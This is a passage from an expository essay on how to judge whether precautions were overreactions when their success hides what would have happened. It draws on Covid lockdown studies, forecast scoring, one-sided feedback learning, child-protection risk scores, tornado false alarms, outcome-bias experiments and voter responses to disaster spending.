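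One objection is that infections may already have been falling when the lockdown began. The statistician Simon Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 Fatal Infection Trajectories from Daily Mortality Data*, reconstructed when people who died had caught the virus and found that infections probably were falling by then. If so, voluntary changes and earlier advice had already done much to reduce infections, and a model that attributes most of the reduction to the lockdown will overstate what an earlier lockdown would have achieved. Wood's estimates are uncertain because the time from infection to death varies a great deal. His result is also consistent with the view that earlier action of some kind would have saved many lives.

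Another objection is that the figure of 23,000 covers only the first wave. Some people who would have been spared in April might have caught the virus the following winter, before they could get a vaccine. The figure also leaves out the harm a lockdown does, although an earlier one might have been shorter.

The Inquiry blamed Boris Johnson's government for locking down too late, but also said that a lockdown might have been avoidable. Johnson called the Inquiry incoherent. The two findings are compatible, because the Inquiry thought that milder measures might have been enough in February and early March, but that by mid-March it was too late for them. However, the findings rely on different outcomes that never happened, and there is less evidence for the one in which milder measures worked.

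The first restrictions seem right given what governments knew beforehand. By mid-March, hospitals in northern Italy were running out of beds, and Ferguson's group had forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. Governments could lift restrictions within weeks if they had acted too early, but they could not undo the infections caused by waiting. This argument weakened as the months passed and governments learned who was most at risk. It can't justify every later rule, such as a long school closure, without separate evidence.

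Compared with what would have happened without them, the restrictions and the public's own caution together almost certainly saved a very large number of lives in the spring of 2020. It is still uncertain how many of those lives the legal orders saved, so this comparison does not settle whether the orders were an overreaction.

### Why some missing outcomes are easier to recover

Scientists can estimate what the Montreal Protocol achieved, even without a second atmosphere for comparison, because chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whether or not governments sign a treaty. Chemists can measure the reaction in a laboratory and use the results to calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the protocol. Laboratory experiments can't show how Londoners would have behaved in April 2020 without a lockdown, because that would have depended on what they read, feared and saw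 their neighbours doing.

When the mechanism is uncertain, cases where no precaution was taken can still provide evidence, but only if they really went without it and were unaffected by the cases where it was taken. Small American firms ignored the millennium bug but relied on banks and suppliers that had prepared for it. Covid-19 spread between European countries, whose governments followed the same news from Italy and imposed restrictions within about two weeks of one another. Eleven such countries provide much less evidence than eleven independent experiments would.

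Sometimes people can test what would have happened without the precaution. An organisation that repaired its software for the millennium bug, for example, could have kept an unrepaired copy on a spare machine, disconnected from everything else, and let it run past midnight on sample data. This would have shown which repairs had mattered, at a tiny fraction of what the repairs cost, though not what happens when thousands of systems fail together.

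## Whether a long record shows who judges risk well

A single quiet season shows so little that the residents could instead ask how well the council and its engineers have judged risk over many years. That longer record may be no more informative, though, because the council's own choices about precautions determine what anyone can observe. By contrast, a few hundred operations are strong evidence about a surgeon, even though one patient's death is weak evidence.

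### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a calibrated engineer puts the chance of a flood at 5% in each of many seasons, floods should occur in about one in twenty of them.

Someone can be calibrated without knowing much. If the river floods in 5% of seasons, an engineer who forecasts a 5% chance every autumn is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who measures the snow upstream might forecast 50% in one season out of ten and 0% in the other nine, and be just as well calibrated. The colleague's forecasts are much more useful, because a council using them would need the barrier in only a tenth of seasons.

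A scoring rule can distinguish the engineer who always says 5% from the colleague. Under one common rule, a flood counts as 1 and no flood as 0, and the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result. The engineer's average penalty is 0.0475, and the colleague's is 0.025.

This rule is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. If someone thinks the chance is *q* but reports *r*, the expected penalty is

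*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when *r* equals *q*. An engineer who believes 5% but says 30% to frighten the council adds about 0.06 to the expected penalty. If nobody prevented the floods, scoring over enough seasons would show which officials habitually exaggerate.

### When a warning changes the result

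Suppose the council hires the full barrier whenever the forecast is above 2%. The streets then stay dry after each of the colleague's 50% warnings, and each warning gets a penalty of 0.25. Someone who said 0% every season would get a perfect score. The engineers could instead forecast what will happen after the council has responded, but the honest forecast would be 0% every time, which would not help the council decide whether to hire the barrier.

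*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in computer models that use an agency's past cases to estimate risks to children. If investigators protected some of those children, the children's cases look less dangerous than they were. A model fitted to the observed outcomes will underestimate the risk to the children whom an investigation helps most, and an agency that trusted the model might stop investigating their cases. A model that correctly estimated the risk children would face without an investigation would appear inaccurate, because investigators had prevented some of the harm it predicted.

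Coston and colleagues therefore want to compare forecasts with what would have happened without the intervention. The cases where nobody intervened are usually the less dangerous ones, but analysts can correct for this if they know how likely each case was to go without intervention. Suppose the council receives a 50% flood forecast in 100 seasons and randomly chooses ten of them in which to leave the town unprotected. If the town floods in five of those ten, it would have flooded in about 50 of the 100 seasons without protection, so the forecasts were good.

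When interventions aren't assigned by lot, analysts have to estimate each case's chance of receiving one. Coston and colleagues combine these estimates with a model of the outcomes, so that the answer is right if either the estimates or the model is right. Their method makes the usual assumption that nothing important went unmeasured, and it also requires every kind of case to have had some chance of going without the intervention. They suggest leaving out cases where intervention was nearly certain. This is sensible, but those will often be the cases with the most alarming forecasts, which people most want to check.

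### Why excessive caution goes uncorrected

Residents who can see only their streets find out whether their town chose correctly only if it went without the full barrier. Computer scientists call this one-sided feedback. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner who must accept or reject each item and gets feedback only on those she accepts. She makes a mistake if she eats a bad apple or throws away a good one, but she has to eat an apple to find out which it was. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prisoner whom the authorities refuse to release because they predict another crime. They will never learn whether the prisoner would have committed it.

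Suppose only one variety of apple is good, and the learner doesn't know which. If someone told her whether each apple was good, she could throw them all away until she heard that one had been good, and would make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, she learns only about the apples she eats, so she might throw away good ones forever. She can avoid this by eating each apple with probability *p*. Out of *T* apples, she will then eat at most about *pT* bad ones, and throw away about 1/*p* good ones before she finds the good variety. The total is smallest when *p* is 1/√*T*, which gives about 2√*T* mistakes, or 20 in 100 apples and 200 in 10,000. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved a general bound of this form, as Raman and colleagues explain. Chase and Mehalel (2025) showed in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner can also manage without randomness.

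If only one variety is bad, the problem is easy even with one-sided feedback. The learner eats everything until she finds the bad variety, and again makes one mistake. Similarly, a town that is too bold will sooner or later learn from a flood which seasons are dangerous, though the flood will cost it 100 million, while a town that hires the barrier every season never learns which seasons are safe.

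Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe a closely related bias that they call the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People and organisations repeat what has worked and drop what has not, so if an option looks worse at first than it is, they stop trying it and never correct the mistake. Denrell and March show that this biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk itself.

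Suppose 1,000 towns each go without a barrier until their first flood and then hire the full barrier every season. If the chance of a flood in any season is 1%, the barrier isn't worth its rent, but after twenty seasons about 180 towns will have flooded and will be paying for it permanently. If the chance is 5%, the barrier is worth hiring, and floods keep giving the towns without it evidence that they were wrong. About 640 towns will have flooded after twenty seasons, and about 950 after sixty.

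Careful reasoning doesn't prevent this. The council whose engineers were split between a 9% and a 1% chance would hire the full barrier every season without ever finding out which estimate was right. If the true chance was 1%, it would overpay by an average of 1 million a season.

### The cost of finding out

Like the apple-taster, the council could occasionally leave the town unprotected to test its estimate. By that estimate, each unprotected season would cost 3 million more on average than hiring the barrier. A quiet season would lower the risk estimate only from 5% to 4.8%, so the experiment doesn't seem worth the expense for one town.

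A river authority with hundreds of towns has more to gain, because all of them can use what it learns. It can also choose where to take the risk, perhaps by drawing lots among places where a flood would cover only fields. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners who choose which apple to try next. In some problems, this freedom ensures that mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples, while in others they still grow roughly as its square root. These results treat all mistakes as equally bad. For floods, the bigger advantage is being able to make mistakes where they do less harm, though fields may flood under conditions that would spare a town, so the lessons may not carry over.

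Denrell and March note that learners also return to abandoned options if they adapt slowly or remember past results poorly. A council that has forgotten the last flood will be quicker to try a season without a barrier. But these learners are more likely to keep choosing options that really are bad.

Deliberate exposure is unacceptable when one mistake could kill thousands of people, and useless when it could kill everyone. It is also very slow for rare disasters. Suppose experts disagree about whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. It would take about 2,560 unprotected years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one for the lower chance. No government would try this, so governments have to learn from evidence short of the disaster itself.

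### Choosing between a government and its critics

Even if nobody can measure how well the council judges risk, the public might be able to tell whether the council or its opponents know more. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks when this is possible, with governments and oppositions as the main example. In the model, a decision-maker picks one of several options each period, and an adviser recommends one. The public sees both choices, but only the result of the decision-maker's. One of the two knows everything the other knows, plus enough more to choose better on average. The public doesn't know which one, and each cares only about being picked as the better informed.

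Babichenko concentrates on scoring tests, in which the public gives each period a number that depends on the choice, the advice and the result, then averages the numbers over a long run. The decision-maker wins if the average is positive and the adviser wins if it is negative, with ties always going to the same side. A scoring test identifies the better-informed party if that party, whether the decision-maker or the adviser, can be sure of winning in the long run.

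Such a test exists if both must choose at the same moment, though it is an odd one. With two options, the decision-maker gains the value of the result if her choice matches the adviser's and loses it if they differ. All values are positive, so she tries to match him and he tries to avoid a match. Suppose the options are worth 3 and 1 on average. She can guarantee an expected result of at least zero only by taking the better option a quarter of the time. If the adviser names the better option, she expects ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0, and her expected result is also zero if he names the worse one.

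A decision-maker who doesn't know which option is better might take each half the time. An adviser who does know would then name the worse one, and the decision-maker would lose an average of 1 each period. She has to know how the options compare to break even, so she will eventually lose if she has less information than the adviser. If she has more, she can at least break even, and she wins ties.

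The test can be adapted to any number of options and works even if the situation changes every period, but it may need a very long record. In Babichenko's version for a limited number of periods, the proof that a better-informed adviser will win applies only after 16/δ⁴ periods, where δ is the average score the adviser can be sure of gaining. If δ is 0.1, that is 160,000 periods, although a different proof might need fewer.

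The test also encourages bad decisions, since the decision-maker in the example takes the better option only a quarter of the time. If one option is worth 99 and the other 1, and everyone knows it, she takes the better one only 1% of the time. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the welfare the decision-maker could achieve by trying to do well, and she could guarantee half by tossing a coin.

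In politics, the government usually acts first and the opposition responds. Babichenko shows that if one party sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can identify the better-informed party in every situation. This is true whichever party goes first, and even if the same situation repeats forever.

### When the council plays safe

For the river town, the full barrier is the safe option and going without it is the risky one. Who speaks first matters in choices like this.

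A scoring test can show whether the adviser or the council is better informed, provided the adviser makes his recommendation before the council decides. The public ignores every season in which the council hires the barrier. When the council goes without, everyone can see what both options were worth, and the public counts against the adviser however much worse his recommendation was than the alternative. Ties go to the adviser. If he is better informed, he gives the best advice every time and can't lose on average. If the council is better informed, it goes without the barrier whenever it knows he is wrong, and the result shows his mistake. But when he wrongly advises against the barrier, a council that cared only about winning would let the town flood to prove him wrong.

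If the council decides first, as real councils usually do, no scoring test can show whether the council or the adviser is better informed. Suppose the council hires the barrier and the adviser objects. He may know that the river will stay low, but an adviser who knew nothing could have made the same objection, and the public will never see what would have happened that season without the barrier.

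The proof depends on how the public scores a season with the barrier. If some reply from the adviser could make that score negative, he could give that reply every time, whatever he knew. The council would then either lose to an adviser who knew no more than it did or do best by leaving the town unprotected every season, whatever it knew. A fair test can't allow either result, so hiring the barrier must never count against the council. Babichenko also shows that ties have to go to whoever moves first, so a council that hires the barrier every season wins, however little it knows about the river.

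The result assumes that nobody can see how high the river rose behind the barrier. If water marks or a gauge showed this, the public could compare how well each side's choices would have turned out.

Without such evidence, a long record would not show who judges risk better, even if both sides were honest. Babichenko describes a case in which the safe option is worth 2, the risky one is worth either 1 or 3, and each side favours whichever it thinks better. In a third of periods both favour the safe option, in a third both favour the risky one, and in the rest the decision-maker chooses the safe option while the adviser recommends the risky one. The public would see the same record whether the adviser or the decision-maker knew more, but the risky option would have been worth 3 in four-fifths of the disputed periods in the first case and only two-fifths in the second.

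### Ways around the result

These theorems are about scoring tests, which treat every period alike. When both sides choose at once, the public can do better if it varies its rule from period to period. For example, it could use the matching test only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and in the other periods give the decision-maker a small chance of winning that rises as her results improve. Only 100 of the first 10,000 periods would be tests, so nearly all her decisions would be good, and the public would still very probably pick the right party in the end.

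Babichenko proves that when the decision-maker goes first, no test within a very broad class can both identify the better-informed party and encourage the best decisions. An ignorant adviser could copy whatever a well-informed one would have done to win. It is not yet known whether some test could identify the better-informed party if the public accepted worse decisions.

The model also simplifies real disputes. In it, one side knows everything the other knows, whereas in practice the engineers may understand the river and the residents may understand the drains. Its officials care only about their reputations, though most real officials also care about the flood.

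The most practical solution is to ask both sides not only what they would choose but also to forecast the result of whatever the decision-maker does. The public can then compare their squared errors, and the better-informed side will have the smaller ones. Babichenko remarks that astute politicians often prefer to discuss the consequences of options nobody took. In the river town, conditions in the streets behind a full barrier would be too easy to forecast, so the two sides should forecast the height of the river upstream. The public could also let them take turns in charge and compare their results.

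### Which families to investigate

Child protection agencies make thousands of similar decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studies a Colorado county where teams of social workers investigate about 30% of the families reported to them. Hospital records cover children whether or not their families were investigated, so researchers can see what happened in the cases the teams didn't investigate.

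From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see a computer-generated risk score, from 1 to 20, only for households chosen by lottery. The score predicted whether the child would be in foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's history with the agency. The teams were free to ignore it. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children.

When the teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. If the score made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance alone just under 5% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming, and the number of repeat reports to the agency didn't clearly fall. The teams didn't investigate more families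 when they could see the score.

The best evidence about the teams' judgment comes from the children they chose not to investigate. Because of the lottery, any effect of the score on later harm among these children should reflect whom the teams left alone. With the score, the harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, though this result is also only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. These results, which took 17 months and a lottery to obtain, suggest that the teams had become better at recognising who was in danger.

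Grimon and Mills then asked whether the agency should simply have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. The law didn't allow them to test this, so they estimated the best result it could have produced, using the families whose scores the teams couldn't see. When the team's decision matched the score, Grimon and Mills used the recorded outcome. When the team had investigated a child with a lower score, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. When the team hadn't investigated a high-scoring child, they subtracted a range of possible benefits of investigating from the harm that had occurred.

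Even under these generous assumptions, following the score did no better than leaving the decision to teams who could see it, as long as a visit prevented less than one standard deviation of harm. For comparison, children who went into foster care differed from other children by about half a standard deviation. The teams' advantage could have been due to chance, so this doesn't prove that they beat the score, but it gives the agency little reason to replace them. A river authority could do the same by giving its critics the benefit of the doubt about every unseen season and checking whether their policy would have done better.

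### Tornado warnings and false alarms

Taking shelter doesn't stop a tornado, so forecasters can check their warnings whatever the public does. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report in *Cry Wolf Effect?* that American forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes, and that about three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. The false alarms include warnings of tornadoes that struck at another time or place, or that nobody could confirm.

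False alarms waste people's time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. A greater worry is that people will ignore warnings after repeated false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

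Later research casts doubt on the simple view that false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In 2016, Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States, where nearly 90% of warnings in a typical respondent's county had been false. Respondents' beliefs about the false alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate. Neither the actual rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it.

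Other studies have had mixed results. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Trainor and others (2015) in which the actual share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) found that lowering the share of false alarms didn't significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings. Ripberger and others (2015) found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the forecasters.

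Simmons and Sutter's result shouldn't be dismissed, because they counted deaths, whereas the surveys depend on what people say they did. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their analysis missed. If false alarms do lead to more deaths, it is probably not because people keep an accurate count of them and stop trusting warnings.

A low share of false alarms doesn't prove forecasters are skilful either. They can reduce it by warning only when they are surer, but then they miss more tornadoes. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) said that "our skill hasn't changed" and that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning." Simmons and Sutter estimated that fewer false alarms and earlier warnings affected casualties about equally, and concluded that trading one kind of error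 for the other would not save lives. Anyone judging the forecasters therefore needs to know how many tornadoes they missed as well as how many false alarms they gave.

### What a usable record requires

To know in twenty years whose judgment to trust, the river authority has to start keeping records now. Each autumn, before the council votes, the engineers and their critics should write down the chance that the river will pass a given height at an upstream gauge, and the chance that it would then flood an unprotected town. The authority can check the first forecast against the gauge readings whether or not the council hires a barrier, and the second against what happens in towns without one.

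The authority should include in its record the seasons when nobody warned of a flood, since a list of warnings leaves out the floods that everyone missed. It should also record why each council did or didn't hire a barrier, so that later analysts can tell whether the unprotected towns were a fair sample.

One town won't provide enough evidence. Over twenty unprotected seasons, the expected number of floods is one if the chance of a flood each season is 5% and 0.2 if it is 1%, and a run with no floods is quite likely in either case. Across twenty such towns, the expected totals are twenty and four, which are easy to tell apart. But neighbouring towns on the same river tend to flood in the same seasons, so twenty of them may provide little more evidence than one. The authority should therefore choose towns on different rivers.

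## How people and voters judge precautions

Few towns keep records like that. Most precautions are judged more quickly, by people who paid for them and then saw nothing happen. Many sensible residents may call the barrier an overreaction. Whether that is evidence that the council decided badly depends on how people reach such verdicts, and on whether they would have judged a better decision more kindly.

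### Ratings of a dam repair and a blackout

Kominsky and colleagues found no earlier research on how ordinary people judge overreactions, so they ran three experiments with two invented stories. In one, a dam might fail and flood a town, so the town starts an expensive construction project that displaces half of it. In the other, a power company imposes rolling blackouts in the hottest weeks of the year to avoid destructive wildfires. Adults in the United States rated each response online, from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction"). They rated it once before learning what happened and again afterwards. The stories described the risk as high or low but gave no probability.

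| Average rating before people knew the outcome | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, dam** | 55.5 | 76.2 |
| **First experiment, blackouts** | 62.4 | 71.4 |
| **Second experiment, both stories** | 58.4 | 71.1 |

All six averages are above 50 by more than chance would explain. People took the risk into account, but they thought even the response to a high risk was somewhat excessive, and they thought so before they knew whether the disaster would happen.

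The 320 people in the first experiment then learned the outcome. In both stories they gave higher ratings, meaning more of an overreaction, when there was no disaster. When the risk to the dam was high, the average rating for the same project was above 50 (too much) if the dam held and below 50 (too little) if it failed. The second experiment, with 321 people, gave similar results. The average was 57 after a good outcome and 42 after a disaster. Whether the response was meant to prevent the disaster or only to limit the damage made no detectable difference.

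These figures don't show that success turns people against a precaution. In the second experiment, the average was about 65 before anyone knew the outcome, and it fell by about 8 points after a success and about 23 after a disaster. Most people who called a successful precaution an overreaction had disliked it from the start. They had also read that it succeeded, which the residents of the river town never find out.

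In the first experiment, people rated a successful response as more appropriate if the story explained how it had prevented the disaster, though the average rating was above 50 either way. A council with a water mark on its barrier could give residents such an explanation.

### Which possibilities come to mind

Nobody can think through everything that might happen, so some psychologists suppose that people consider a small sample of possibilities. In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed utility-weighted sampling, in which this sample contains too many extreme outcomes, both good and bad. If a dam has a 5% chance of failing, people who sample this way will very probably think of the failure, so an expensive repair will seem justified. According to norm-weighted sampling, a theory from research on how people judge causes, people instead think of outcomes that are both likely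 and good. They would then hardly ever think of the dam failing, and the repair would seem excessive.

The ratings fit norm-weighted sampling better, and Kominsky and colleagues conclude that people disregard unlikely bad outcomes. But the responses in the stories may have been excessive. Displacing half a town costs a great deal. If it cost half as much as the flood would, it would be worthwhile only if the flood's probability were above 50%. Even a 40% risk, which many people wouldn't call low, would not justify it. Kominsky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the cost and had no objective standard for which ratings were correct. They also did not know whether their disasters were extreme enough to test utility-weighted sampling fairly.

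In the third experiment, 481 people read the high-risk stories, gave a rating, and then read one more statement describing either what would happen because of the response or what would have happened without it. The outcome described was good or bad, and mild, realistic or absurd. In one absurd version, Poseidon comes out of the water, stops the dam from breaking and gives everyone free horses.

Only statements that things would have gone well without the response moved ratings towards "overreaction". They raised the average by about 5 points, while the other kinds of statement lowered it by 3 or 4. People who read them had the fact that the river town's residents lack, but it changed their verdict only slightly. This suggests that when people say "overreaction", they do not mean only that the harm wasn't coming.

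Absurd statements had about the same effect as realistic ones. About 40 people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with vivid accounts of what would have happened, whether from the council or its critics.

A later survey, conducted in January 2021, asked 450 US residents about a real case, the measures against Covid-19. *Intuitive Judgments of "Overreaction" and Their Relationship to Compliance* (2021) reports that people who thought the measures were an overreaction were more likely to say they had disobeyed them. *When you do it right it looks like you're overreacting* (2021), the same researchers' essay for the Social Science Research Council, adds that people who thought the pandemic had been worse were less likely to call the measures an overreaction. Perhaps the deaths persuaded them that the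 measures were necessary. But someone who dislikes the rules for other reasons may both break them and play down the deaths, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

### Judging doctors and gamblers by results

The experiments on near misses gave one example of outcome bias. In the classic demonstration, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions. One patient was a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students gave the physician who chose the operation an average of 0.85 if it succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. When asked, seven of the last eight students said the outcome should not have counted,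 but those seven students' ratings had shown the bias too.

Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, and each person read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. The 1988 figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but they aren't directly comparable because those students read both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier ratings.

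Only 44 of the 705 people who completed the survey, including 13 left out of the main analysis, said that the outcome should not count, so most apparently saw nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result. Those 44 also gave higher ratings after a success, by 0.64 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues tested only one medical story. Everyone in their experiment knew the outcome when rating the decision, so the results can't show whether success raised the ratings, death lowered them, or both.

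Success made the physician look wise but made the dam repair look excessive. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments may help explain the difference. A man chooses a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but at 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across four such pairs, the result of the option nobody took shifted ratings by about 5 points, compared with about 10 for the result people actually got.

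People judging an operation know roughly what the patient faced without it, which was more pain and an earlier death. To judge a barrier, they have to imagine the season without it. If they imagine that the streets would have stayed dry anyway, they will conclude that the council wasted 2 million. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both sets of experiments.

### When a result is fair evidence

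Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable, because a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey avoided this complication by telling students that the physician knew no more than they did.

Suppose half of all councils are careful and go without a flood barrier only when the chance of a flood is 1%, while the other half are careless and go without one even when it is 10%. If a town without a barrier floods, the chance that its council was careless rises from 50% to about 91%, because a flood is ten times as likely under a careless council. Residents who blame the council are therefore reasoning well. If the town stays dry, the chance that its council was careful rises only to about 52%.

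The streets behind a full barrier stay dry whether the council had good reasons for hiring it or none. Dry streets therefore don't show residents what the council knew, so they are not evidence that the decision was an overreaction. Residents may have better grounds for objecting, such as the flood records or the price of a lower barrier. But they could have raised those objections in the autumn, and an objection written down then deserves more weight than the same objection first made in spring.

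Baron and Hershey say that results can also properly be used to improve estimates for similar decisions in the future. For example, someone who draws a red card learns something about the deck if its composition was unknown, but not if it is an ordinary deck, which they already know is half red.

They used such decks to test whether people would choose a decision-maker by luck even when the better choices led to losses. Students imagined a classmate picking decks for both of them, with each red card winning them $20. In one version, the classmate chose an unknown deck first and an ordinary one second. Switching made sense if the first card was black, but not if it was red. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

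These experiments can't show how often people misjudge real precautions. The students could treat the 8% death rate as a fact, so any effect of the outcome on their ratings was an error. Residents of a real town have only an estimate from engineers who may be wrong or have a motive to exaggerate, so it could be reasonable for them to change their opinion when they learn the outcome. The people who rated the dam and the blackouts also didn't have to move house or go without power themselves.

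Experiments may also overstate how well the public judges precautions. Kominsky and colleagues excluded anyone who answered a factual question about the stories wrongly, but residents who forget what the engineers said can still vote. The exclusions removed about a third of participants in the first experiment and nearly half in the second.

### Blame after an attack

The dam experiments concerned precautions that officials took, but officials also have to consider how the public will treat them if they leave one out. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) examines this problem using terrorist attacks. In a pilot survey of 60 students, 55% thought the US government should set its priorities by weighing both how likely each attack was and how bad it would be, while only 1% thought it should concentrate on the attacks the public would blame it for.

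Another 111 students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various attacks, and later rated how likely each attack was. On a scale from 0 to 6, blame averaged 3.50 for an attack with a hijacked airliner and 2.90 for one with a truck bomb, although the students thought the truck bomb was more likely. Ratings of blame and likelihood were almost uncorrelated (coefficients between 0.06 and 0.09). The students also assigned about as much blame for an attack that killed 50 people as other students did for one that killed 300.

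Experts in decision-making did little better. Nearly 300 members of a society of decision analysts, whose work often involves weighing outcomes by probability, said how much priority the government should give to preventing each of 14 attacks. On average, their priorities correlated at 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood.

McGraw and colleagues then gave some people a ranking of twelve attacks by likelihood that they said came from risk experts. People who saw the ranking gave higher priority to the likelier attacks, but it had no detectable effect on how much they would blame the government. About 18 people made each kind of judgment, so this is only modest evidence that such information can't change blame.

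McGraw and colleagues conclude that officials face a dilemma between trying to prevent terrorism and trying to prevent blame. This seems somewhat too pessimistic. Even if the public ignores likelihood, officials who want to avoid blame have reason to consider it, because an unlikely attack is also unlikely to get them blamed. Suppose an official can stop either truck bombs, with a 2% chance, or hijackings, with a 1% chance, and both would do the same damage. If the students' ratings measure amounts of blame, the expected blame is 0.058 for truck bombs and 0.035 for hijackings, so stopping the truck bombs is better for both the official and the public.

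The incentives go wrong when blame doesn't match the damage. If the chance of a truck bomb were 1.1%, the expected blame would be about 0.032, and the official would do better to stop the less likely hijackings. Incentives also go wrong if nobody holds officials responsible for what precautions cost, which was Quiggin's complaint about the millennium bug.

Blaming the government more for a hijacking might be reasonable, because after the attacks of September 2001 people could fairly expect the government to have dealt with that particular danger. McGraw and colleagues checked whether people assigned more blame for attacks that seemed easier to prevent, and found no such pattern. But people rated all twelve attacks as about equally easy to prevent, so there was little chance of finding one.

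Memory can make people judge a precaution even more harshly. McGraw and colleagues cite research in which people estimated the risk of terrorism and, after a year without an attack, remembered their estimates as closer to what had happened than they were. Similarly, a resident who says "I always thought the river would stay low" may sincerely misremember what they thought.

### What voters reward

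Elections provide evidence about judgments that had real consequences. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal spending in 3,141 counties. They separated spending on disaster relief from spending on preparedness. Most of the relief went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, while preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that counties that always vote for the same party or always get more money wouldn't distort the results, and they allowed for national swings from one election to the next.

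The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. On average, spending on preparedness had no effect on the vote. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total.

This figure is an average for the money the government spent, and the next dollar might achieve less. It is also an estimate, since nobody saw the damage that the spending prevented. But preparedness would still have been a good investment even if Healy and Malhotra had overstated its benefits tenfold.

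They suggest several reasons why voters might ignore disaster preparations. People may prefer a cheque to the shared protection of a levee, or they may not notice preparations because the news seldom covers them. The disaster may come after the president has left office, and voters may care little about distant benefits. Voters also can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations, while anyone who receives relief knows what it was worth.

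The study wasn't designed to measure how much each reason matters, but its figures are evidence that impatience isn't the whole explanation. Nearly half of the estimated benefit arrived within one election cycle, so even voters who cared only about the next few years would have had good reason to reward preparedness if they could have seen its effects.

Later research suggests that many people don't understand what preparedness achieves. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that found people opposed this spending because they lacked information or had misconceptions about its advantages over relief, not because they lacked experience with disasters. Living through floods evidently doesn't teach people what a levee is worth, perhaps because they see only the floods it failed to stop. One of the researchers, Bechtel, noted that only 3% of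 federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010 went to preparedness.

According to the 2035 Initiative's summary, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2022 study found that voters wanted more money for both, while legislators were more willing to spend on relief. This is a more favourable picture of voters than Healy and Malhotra's, but it doesn't contradict theirs, because people can favour preparedness in a survey and still forget it when they vote. A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to care about what people remember when they vote.

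### Why the pressure runs both ways

The river town's mayor faces the same incentives. If each season has a 5% chance of a flood, the chance of no flood in a four-year term is about 81%. If renting the barrier wins no votes, a mayor who cares only about re-election will be tempted to save the money and hand out generous relief if the river floods. Healy and Malhotra cite evidence that voters punish governments for floods and droughts, which gives the mayor some reason to prevent a flood, although relief can win back some of those votes.

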